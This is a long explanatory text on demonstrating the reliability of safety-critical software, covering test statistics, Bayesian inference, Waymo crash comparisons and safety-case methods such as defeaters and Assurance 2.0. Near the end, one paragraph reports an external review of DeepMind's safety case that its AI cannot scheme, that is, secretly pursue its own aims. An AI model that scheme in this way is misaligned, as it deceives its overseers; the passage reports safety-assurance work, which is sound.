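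Reliability growth models extrapolate from a program's improvement as engineers fix the faults they find, but reaching a very low failure probability this way can require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing removes the faults that often cause failures and leaves those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

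They also considered other evidence that could fill the gap, such as the record of the development method. If all ten products built with a method have succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should expect the eleventh to succeed with probability 11/12, which is far too low. Running several independently written versions of a program helps less than it might, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, and the description may be wrong.

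Littlewood and Strigini argued that the 10⁻⁹ target is meaningful. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But they concluded that nobody would know whether a system had met the target until it had flown for a very long time.

Computers have since become much faster, and engineers can now run enormous numbers of tests on simulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had moved the limits of what testing can show. But even with a billion simulated demands, confidence in the results depends on the simulator and the program that checks the answers. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what people can show about software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence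 its makers can collect.

### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The zero-failure rule uses "95% confidence" in the classical sense, meaning that if the failure probability were p or worse, the system would pass the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. The rule does not show that, given everything the assessor knows, there is a 95% probability that the failure probability is below p. That is the Bayesian sense of confidence, and a regulator who hears "95% confidence" will probably assume it is the one meant.

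An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A supplier makes two kinds of shutdown function that look the same from outside. Sound ones fail once in 10,000 demands and flawed ones once in 1,000. The buyer wants a function that is better than one in 1,000, and a sample passes 3,000 demands. A flawed function would do that 5% of the time, so the buyer has 95% classical confidence. A sound one would do it 74% of the time. The probability that this one is sound depends on how many sound ones the supplier makes:

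| Share of the supplier's functions that are sound | Classical confidence after 3,000 clean demands | Probability that this function is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 94% |
| 1% | 95% | 13% |

In the last row, most of the functions that pass are flawed and passed only by chance. The classical figure is correct in all three cases, but it isn't what the buyer wants to know.

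The weak point of the Bayesian figure is that it needs a starting belief, or prior. An assessor who has to describe their belief about a tiny failure probability as a full curve will usually pick a convenient shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this shape may add assumptions nobody can justify. This does little harm when the data include many failures, because the data outweigh the prior, but with few or no failures the result can depend heavily on the chosen shape.

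### Updating from the least favourable belief

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to RAND's problem, with an example that shows each step.

The assessor begins with a partial belief. For example, before any road testing, a company is 90% confident that its cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, causing at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. It doesn't specify anything else about how likely different death rates are. It wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

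Many curves fit that belief, and the next step is to find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after a clean record. That curve puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the highest value the belief allows, and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. The claim is false for cars at that rate, but they are the unsafe cars most likely to produce a clean record. Placing the 10% at certain failure, as the worst-case bound does before there is any evidence, would leave too much confidence in the claim, because the first safe mile would rule out certain failure.

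The last step is the ordinary Bayesian update. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are the starting odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by how much better the safe cars explain the clean record:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times e^{(1.09\times10^{-8}-1.09\times10^{-10})\,n}$$

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and this expression reaches 19 at about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the company starts with only 10% confidence, it needs 476 million miles. With these numbers, an assessor who starts with roughly 50% confidence would need RAND's 275 million miles.

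The saving is real only if the company can defend its 90% confidence. That is a strong belief to hold about a car that hasn't yet driven on a road, and a company with a product to sell has an incentive to hold it. The method makes the belief explicit, so a regulator can ask what it is based on. However many clean miles accumulate, the company can never claim a rate below 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, because it expressed no belief about lower values.

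An assessor may instead want the chance of an accident on the next demand. The least favourable prior is different for that purpose, and its upper point moves down as clean demands accumulate. Bishop and colleagues took an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and found that it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the bound for the next one down to 10⁻⁴. Their method gives these values along the way:

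| Accident-free demands | Highest chance of an accident on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.00009 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 |

Early experience lowers the bound the most. The first ten demands cut it by a factor of 25, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 demands cuts it by a factor of about five. The bound never falls below the original claim of 10⁻⁵.

### Software that may have no faults

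Prior belief can support predictions over very long periods if it includes some probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use such a belief to explain how regulators can certify aircraft that nobody could test for a billion hours. In their example, engineers are 95% confident that the software has no critical faults. Let q be the chance of failure per hour if it does have them. After n hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another m is

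$$\frac{0.95+0.05\,(1-q)^{n+m}}{0.95+0.05\,(1-q)^{n}}$$

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result smallest. Even then, the probability of surviving another n hours is nearly 99%, and for another 10n hours it is about 96%. For the observer with no prior opinion, these probabilities were 50% and 9%.

Most of that confidence was there before the test. Without testing, the probability would still be at least 95%, so for the longer period the test has added about one percentage point. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the 95% is justified. The evidence for it comes from careful specification, review and formal verification. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice supports a probability that the software is perfect, not a particular failure rate. They also complained that nobody was collecting the data needed to judge how strong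 that support is, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. The safety record of airliners suggests that high confidence is often deserved, but the Boeing 737 MAX, which Bishop and colleagues cite, shows that it sometimes isn't.

The argument suits aircraft software because engineers can write down what a flight-control function must do and check the program against it. It is harder to apply to driverless cars because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, their core functions rely on machine learning, and engineers lack ways of proving such designs correct. These systems also fail in use, and a single crash caused by the software rules out the hypothesis that this version has no faults, though its failure rate could still be low. A claim of perfection is more promising for a simpler part of the car, such as a separate subsystem that brings it to a safe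 stop, which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. But the subsystem only helps if it detects when it should act.

### Deploying in stages

When a new aircraft type enters service, the regulator needs confidence only in its first months of operation, not its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* estimates that the fleet of one type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in all, compared with perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. But only a few aircraft will be flying in the first six months. If they complete that period without a failure, the experience counts as evidence for the next six months, when the fleet will be larger.

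If each stage is ten times as long as all the experience before it, five stages take a fleet from 1,000 test flights to about 160 million flights in total. On Bloomfield and Rushby's assumptions, the probability at the start of each stage of completing it without a critical failure would be at least 96%.

Staging makes it likely that a fault which causes frequent failures will appear while few aircraft are flying. This helps only if someone watches for near misses as well as accidents and is willing to stop the expansion. Staging does not remove the initial 5% chance of critical faults, and if they are present, one may cause a failure with people on board. The first passengers also face the highest risk, as the table of bounds for the next demand shows.

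Driverless taxis have spread in a similar way. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, first opened to the public in Phoenix, in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. The miles came from letting the public use the cars. According to the 2016 press release, it might not be possible to establish their reliability before doing so.

### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

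By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. By September the total was 271 million, and the company calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo's latest figure for serious crashes is 95% fewer, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

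Two other comparisons help to check the company's figures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and breaks the crashes down by type. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

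The intervals for intersection crashes below come from the paper. The others were calculated from the published figures with a standard method for counts of rare events, treating the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Source | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, with injury | Peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | 96% | 87% to 99% |
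| Between vehicles at intersections, with airbag deployment | Peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Serious enough to report to the police | IIHS | about 50 million | 68% | 60% to 76% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 220.6 million | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 220.6 million | 94% | 82% to 99% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 50 expected at the human rate. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. But the intervals account only for chance, and the results also depend on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that correction, the 82% would be about 73%. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes over different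 periods, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both show fewer crashes, but they don't provide a single estimate of the reduction in San Francisco.

The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and it covers city streets but not freeways. It is strong evidence that the cars have had fewer injury crashes than the drivers around them. It is harder to tell whether they are as safe as a sober, attentive driver.

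None of this settles RAND's original question about deaths. The fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, but that distance is enough for 95% confidence only if there were no deaths. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Serious injuries are far more common, so evidence about them arrives much sooner. It is reasonable to infer that a car that causes fewer serious injuries will also kill fewer people, but the inference would not hold if the car had a rare type of failure that is usually fatal.

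### When past success misleads

All the calculations so far assume that the system stays the same, but developers change the software in driverless cars while the miles accumulate. A strict assessor would restart the count at every update because, as Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993, an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. A company that adds up miles across many versions is measuring the average safety of its past software, and the version on the road today may be better or worse.

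Companies have often pointed instead to the falling number of disengagements, when a human test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider this a poor measure of safety. As a car improves, its test driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because the driver misses times when they should take over.

An assessor need not discard all earlier experience if there is good reason to think the new version, or the new city, is no more dangerous than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of that experience can be kept. In its example, a vehicle moves to an area where 9% of driving scenarios are adverse, down from 14%. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻³. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence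 in that claim is 84.4% with no credit for earlier experience. Crediting 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area as well raises it to only about 90%, and crediting more adds almost nothing. Experience from the new area is much stronger evidence, even when the move is to easier conditions.

Correlation between tests is harder to spot. Suppose engineers run 3,000 demands on the shutdown function in 30 batches, and the demands within each batch are nearly identical. They have made only about 30 independent tests, so the zero-failure rule supports a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.001. Test drives are correlated in the same way when a car drives the same sunny route every day.

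Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who suspects that test results are correlated but isn't sure. They found that if the assessor's starting confidence is too low, a long enough run of successes will reduce it. In some cases, a perfect record also gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. This may be because an unbroken run of successes could come from either a reliable system or an unreliable one tested only in easy conditions, and a few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. However, each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

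The count must also include every failure. If the people or programs checking the results catch only half of failures, a clean record of 3,000 demands supports a bound of 0.002 instead of 0.001. If they cannot detect one kind of failure, no amount of testing can show that it is rare. For driverless cars, the public record has large gaps. IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports from the federal database, and judged that only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes were serious enough to compare with police data. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

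Even a complete count of failures may not show how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by braking for no reason or by letting a dangerous movement through. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two in each way. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show this split. If all four had been needless braking, the zero-failure rule would put the rate of dangerous misses below 6 in 100,000, whereas the corresponding limit would be about 18 in 100,000 if all four had been misses.

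Salako and Muhammad found that conservative methods do not reliably make up for the missing detail, so an assessor who applies them to the bare total can still be dangerously overconfident in the software. Better logs can be hard to get. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out, usually by simulation, whether there would have been a crash without the braking. The study assumes these judgements are correct, so any errors in them would add to the doubt.

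## How does a safety case argue that risk is acceptable?

In a safety case, engineers explain in writing why a system's overall risk is acceptable, so that a regulator or another engineer can check their reasoning. Even good test results cover only some of the ways a system could cause harm, so the engineers have to show how those results combine with design analyses, inspections and operating records to support the conclusion.

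Safety cases grew out of British regulation that made companies justify their own safety measures. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces them to the nuclear industry, which began using them for its designs after the 1957 Windscale accident and was required to by law from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed wider changes to health and safety law. It argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Offshore oil kept an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The official inquiry recommended safety cases. Within a decade of their adoption, the industry's reportable accidents had fallen by more than 75%, though other changes may have contributed.

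The alternative to a safety case is a list of required tasks. The aircraft software guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but don't state why meeting them makes the software safe. Safety cases have to include that reasoning, though early ones often buried it in long prose. Three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 had to annotate and cross-reference every one to find its argument. So during the 1990s engineers began to set out the argument as a hierarchy of claims.

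A modern case describes the system, its setting and its hazards (the ways it could cause harm). It then states claims about safety, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), also recommends stating known deficiencies and the limits within which the case is valid. There is no universally agreed format.

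### A case for an insulin pump

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses a hypothetical insulin pump as its example. The pump delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can be fatal. The upper levels of the case below follow the paper's, but the failure rate and the test result are invented.

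- The pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - The risk of hypoglycaemia is acceptably low.
    - The risk of excess insulin during continuous background delivery is acceptably low.
    - The risk of excess insulin during an extra dose, such as one at a mealtime, is acceptably low.
      - The risk from a mistake in a dose the patient requests is acceptably low.
      - The pump gives an unrequested dose less than once in a million hours.
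        - Evidence: 3 million hours of simulated use without an unrequested dose.
    - The risk of excess insulin while the patient prepares the pump for use is acceptably low.
  - The risks of high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction are acceptably low.

Each claim rests on the subclaims or evidence indented beneath it. A full case would continue every branch down to evidence. By the zero-failure rule, the simulation gives 95% confidence, in the classical sense, that unrequested doses occur less than once per million hours.

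The evidence in a safety case cannot show that one pump failure in a million hours is rare enough. Hawkins and colleagues attach a definition of "adequately safe" to the top claim, and the engineers have to defend that definition separately. If the definition is too lenient, they can support every claim in the case even though the pump is too dangerous to use.

### Two ways of drawing the argument

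Engineers usually draw this structure as a diagram. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British company Adelard. A claim in CAE is called a "goal" in GSN, and evidence is called a "solution". The notations use different shapes, and their arrows point in opposite directions. Rushby considers them otherwise similar, but finds that their users emphasise different things.

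GSN concentrates on the argument's structure and has separate symbols for context and assumptions. A GSN diagram of the pump would show that the argument depends on a particular list of hazards and a particular definition of routine use. CAE puts more weight on the justification for each step. A CAE diagram would have an argument box between the top claim and the hazards, explaining why controlling these hazards makes the pump safe.

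Neither notation guarantees a good argument. Rushby also complains that some of their elements have no exact meaning, and in 2015 GSN's users were still debating how to interpret its context symbol. Such ambiguity can hide gaps in a case. If the engineers who wrote "routine use" meant use at home, and a hospital assumes it includes wards, the diagram will look complete to both even though the case covers only home use.

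### Separating safety from confidence

A fault in the program that checks the pump's simulation results would make the evidence misleading, but it would not directly give a patient too much insulin. Hawkins and colleagues use this difference to divide the case in two. The safety argument contains only claims that bear directly on the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A separate confidence argument explains why people should trust the safety argument and its evidence.

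Safety cases become long and rambling when authors add anything that might bear on safety "just in case". Reviewers then struggle to see which claims have weak support, and authors can leave out something essential without noticing.

Assurance claim points connect the two arguments. On a GSN diagram, each is a small black rectangle on a link, marking something that the safety argument takes for granted. There are three kinds:

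| Link in the pump's case | What the confidence argument has to justify |
|---|---|
| Between the hazards and the top claim | Controlling these hazards is enough to make the pump adequately safe |
| Between the argument and its hazard list | The list is complete, correct and suitable for this pump |
| Between the unrequested-dose claim and the simulation | The simulation is a suitable test, and its results are trustworthy |

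At each point, the engineers give their reasons for believing the assertion, identify the gaps in their knowledge, and argue that the remaining gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps "assurance deficits". In one of their examples, the deficit is the possibility that a word processor has corrupted the pump's design document. They accept it because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and because tests of the finished pump would probably reveal an error in the document.

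If a gap is too serious to accept, engineers can collect more evidence or add an independent line of argument. They can also change the pump or restrict its use. For example, a backup valve that physically limits the dose would make the safety case depend less on the software tests.

Hawkins and colleagues also recommend examining the whole case for shared weaknesses after checking each link. For example, if the simulation and a mathematical analysis of the software rest on the same design document, one error in that document could invalidate both.

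They report from preliminary experience that separating the arguments made them clearer and the core safety argument shorter, but they measured neither effect. A large safety case may also have too many links for each to get its own confidence argument, so its writers have to choose which links to justify and can choose badly.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Reviewers mostly judge such arguments without calculating a probability. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one positively. Many reviewers instead look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the case might be wrong.

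*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) describes three kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a report that a pump gave a patient an unrequested dose. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the engineers may have simulated an older version of the software. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The simulation may have run correctly but left out radio interference, in which case 3 million simulated hours without a failure would be weak evidence that a pump is safe when worn next to a phone.

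The difference affects what engineers do next. If they simulated the wrong version, they can repeat the simulation with the right one. If they left out interference, they need a different test. If a pump did give an unrequested dose, they may have to change the pump or weaken the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) compares defeaters, the ways an argument could fail, with hazards, the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers search systematically for hazards, and should search just as hard for defeaters. People who build a safety case for their own product tend to interpret evidence in its favour. Outside reviewers help to correct this, but often join only near the end of the work. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding flaws.

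### Why nine out of ten is not 90%

Goodenough and colleagues score a claim by identifying its defeaters, counting how many the engineers have eliminated, and writing the result as a fraction. If the engineers eliminate nine of ten defeaters for the unrequested-dose claim, the score is 9/10. This score is called a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who proposed supporting a theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false.

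A claim with a score of 9/10 can have much less or much more than a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the remaining doubt is that a worn valve causes frequent unrequested doses, and engineers think there is a 40% chance that it does. The claim then has at most a 60% chance of being true. If the remaining doubt is far-fetched, the chance could be well above 90%. The score counts all doubts equally, a problem that Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged and left for later work.

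The score also depends on how the argument is divided up. The paper's example is a small program with four blocks of code and two possible routes through them. One successful test runs three of the blocks. If the argument goes block by block, the test eliminates three of four doubts, for a score of 3/4. If it goes route by route, the same test eliminates one of two, for a score of 1/2. Scores from different arguments are therefore not comparable, since one doubt remains in both cases.

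More evidence can leave the score unchanged. If the engineers extended the pump's simulation to 6 million hours without a failure, the zero-failure rule would let them rule out a failure rate half as high. But the score would stay the same because it counts eliminated doubts, and they had already eliminated the doubt that the test was too short.

Goodenough and colleagues defend the method by assigning probabilities to errors in their small program. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of a serious error, the program has a 99.6% chance of having none before testing and a 99.9% chance afterwards. They think the rise from 0/4 to 3/4 better explains why the test is valuable. That rise shows which doubts the test removed, but someone deciding whether to use the program also needs to know how likely it is to work.

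A score is also easy to inflate. An author could raise 9/10 to 99/100 by adding 90 trivial doubts and dismissing them. A reviewer who found a serious new doubt would lower 9/10 to 9/11. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each doubt is in the case, how much damage it could do, and why it was dismissed. Those records would be more useful to the pump's reviewers than the score.

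### Grading the strength of knowledge

Reviewers can also grade the knowledge behind each claim. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, treat a claim as true or false only if the knowledge about it is strong. Otherwise it is uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Question for the pump's simulation |
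|---|---|
| Direction | Do enough representative results point the same way, and did anyone look for contrary evidence? |
| Interpretation | Is it clear what a clean simulated hour means for a real patient? |
| Source | Do the people who ran the simulation have a conflict of interest, and if so, has a trusted outsider verified the results? |
| Method | Did they follow recognised practice, or have independent experts approved a new method? |

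If the manufacturer ran the simulation and nobody outside the company verified it, the evidence fails the third criterion, no matter how many hours it covers. Engineers may still treat a claim as an assumption if they can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. For example, they might assume that the battery voltage stays within limits if the pump monitors the voltage and raises an alarm when it goes outside them.

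Uncertainty about a supporting claim then carries over to the claim it supports. In an example from Hafver and colleagues, there is strong evidence that a machine-learning tool detects as many cracks in test photographs as human experts do. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. Because that doubt is unresolved, Hafver and colleagues classify the claim that the tool performs as well as a physical inspection as uncertain.

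This grading makes it hard to hide weak knowledge behind a precise number, but it also discards information, because "uncertain" can describe both a claim that is probably true and one that is little better than a guess. Under the method, every unresolved uncertainty is a reason to refine the argument, even though some would cost far more to settle than the risk justifies. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested the method on real cases.

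### The order of assessment in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby combine several of these ideas in a framework called Assurance 2.0. Its assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters, and finally decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They may also calculate probabilities, but only for a case that is already sound.

The argument is sound only if the subclaims at each step guarantee the claim above them. In the pump's case, controlling the listed hazards does not guarantee safety, because the list may omit one. The engineers therefore add a sideclaim that the list includes every credible hazard and that they have considered the hazards in combination. This makes the step logically complete. The sideclaim may still be false, but because it is stated explicitly, reviewers can ask for evidence to support it.

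Hawkins and colleagues expect most steps in a safety case to make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and they use the confidence argument to explain why that is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that if the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

They also separate what the engineers measured from what they want to conclude. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat and found fewer per square foot in the engines than in the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed armour more than the fuselage did, because the analysts had examined only aircraft that survived, and those hit in the engines had often failed to return. For the pump, the engineers measured 3 million clean hours in a simulator, and they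 still have to argue that the result applies to pumps worn by patients.

Evidence also has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The clean simulation is substantial evidence because it is about 20 times as likely from a pump that never gives unrequested doses as from one that gives them once in a million hours. It provides no evidence about doses too small for the checking program to detect.

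When reviewers raise a defeater in the second stage, they treat the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on that claim, as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater. If the doubt proves correct, the engineers have to change the argument or the pump, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept. If the doubt proves mistaken, they keep it on record so later reviewers needn't investigate it again. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts about the reasoning, because fixing the reasoning may force engineers to rebuild the branches below it.

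Some doubts will survive, and the last stage sorts them by the risk they pose:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above the agreed threshold, so the engineers have to remove or reduce it.
- A minor doubt is tolerable alone but may not be in large numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be acceptable and 100 might not.
- A group of minor doubts is manageable if its combined risk stays below the threshold.
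- Negligible doubts are trivial even together, such as warnings about programming style.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain. The engineers also have to consider the worst that could happen if they have misclassified a doubt.

### Could a real case be indefeasible?

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Doubts may remain if the assessors know about them and are confident that they don't matter. Engineers can stop working on the case once it meets this standard.

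The requirement that a safety case be indefeasible is impossible to meet if read literally. In the 2020 version, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and there may always be such doubts. Goodenough and colleagues assume that no list of defeaters is ever complete. For example, the flaw in the particle collider's safety argument was found only after the machine had been running for five years.

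In their later paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for confidence that no overlooked doubt would change the decision. Engineers can plausibly reach that confidence for parts of the pump. If its battery voltage is too low to harm anyone, it is hard to imagine a discovery that would overturn the claim about electric shock. Confidence is much harder to reach for the hazard list or the software, and harder still for the way thousands of patients will use the device. Because the standard rests on confidence, two competent teams can disagree about whether a case meets it, and a team that believes it does can be wrong.

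*Understanding* (2026) links the search for defeaters to fallibilism, the philosophical view that any belief might turn out to be mistaken. A fallibilist can accept indefeasibility as a reason to stop looking for defeaters for now, but not as a guarantee that none will be found later. Reviewers can therefore ask what they could still learn that would make them withdraw approval. If anyone has a credible answer, there is more work to do, though this test can only reveal defeaters that the reviewers are able to imagine.

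Two practical problems remain even with this weaker reading. First, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), an Assurance 2.0 case is hard to keep up to date when developers change the software continually, because doubts that were resolved for one version can return in the next. Second, when Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to an AI system, they doubted that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyberattack. They had to assess the risk that this doubt left, but nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that no one has thought of yet.

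A safety case can fail without any new discovery because its argument is incomplete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its AI lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly pursue aims of its own. DeepMind had listed important defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

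### Does resolving a doubt add confidence?

Suppose a reviewer asks whether the engineers simulated the same software they installed in the pump, and the engineers prove that they did. Goodenough and colleagues would say that confidence in the pump has increased, because there is one fewer reason to doubt it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the same principle.

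Bloomfield and Rushby hold that disproving a doubt about a claim, called a defeater, only restores the earlier assessment of the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that confidence after engineers have dealt with the defeaters is often effectively the same as before. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for assessing confidence in which defeaters lower confidence in a claim and ordinary evidence raises it.

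Specifying what the original confidence included resolves much of the disagreement. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident in the unrequested-dose claim after allowing for a 4% chance that the engineers simulated the wrong software, in which case she assumes the claim would be false. Proving that they simulated the right software would raise her confidence to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%.

A second assessor is also 90% confident but never thought about software versions. When the reviewer raises the issue, he too gives it a 4% chance, and his confidence falls to 0.96 × 0.90, or about 86%. The proof only restores his confidence to 90%, whereas it increased the first assessor's.

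Neither assessor could have expected the investigation to raise their confidence on average. Beforehand, the first assessor's confidence had a 96% chance of rising to 94% and a 4% chance of falling to zero, which averages out to the 90% she started with. If a company's investigations always increase its confidence, it is probably investigating only doubts it expects to dismiss, or ignoring bad news.

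A long search can give the second assessor a further reason for confidence. If skilled outsiders raise 40 serious doubts and every one proves mistaken, the engineers were probably also careful about things that nobody checked. This holds only if the outsiders would have found real flaws, because a badly designed pump would also pass 40 easy questions.

The choice affects calculations. In an invented example, Barrett and colleagues started with 17% confidence in a claim before considering any defeaters, and assumed that refuting one would raise it to 25%. On Bloomfield and Rushby's view, it should have stayed at 17%. The increase is justified only if the original 17% already allowed for that doubt, so anyone who claims such an increase should be able to show that the starting figure did so.

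## Can confidence be calculated through an argument?

An assessor can calculate how much confidence the top claim of a safety case deserves. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen methods for doing this. In most of them, the assessor gives each piece of evidence a probability, chooses a rule for each step of the argument, and works upwards to the top claim.

Suppose an assessor is judging one step of the insulin pump's case. She is 80% confident that the engineers ran the simulation as they describe, 95% confident that such a simulation would support the claim about unrequested doses, and 90% confident in the sideclaim that they simulated the same software they installed in the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply these three numbers in an example of their own and get 0.684, so she would be about 68% confident in the claim.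 This confidence is separate from any probability stated in the claim, such as "less than once in a million hours".

Numbers can make a judgement clearer or give it false authority. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. They also note that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks while engineers worried about how the seals would behave in the cold. They think numbers are most useful when standards grade functions by integrity level, because engineers then have to decide how much evidence they can leave out for a less dangerous function.

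### When every subclaim has to be true

Suppose a claim depends on three subclaims, and the assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in them. If all three have to be true and they are independent, her confidence in the claim is the product:

$$0.90\times 0.85\times 0.80 = 0.612$$

If she doesn't know whether the subclaims are independent, she can add the doubts instead. Doubts of 10%, 15% and 20% add up to 45%, which leaves 55% confidence. This is the lowest value that fits her three numbers, and it is correct if no two subclaims are false together.

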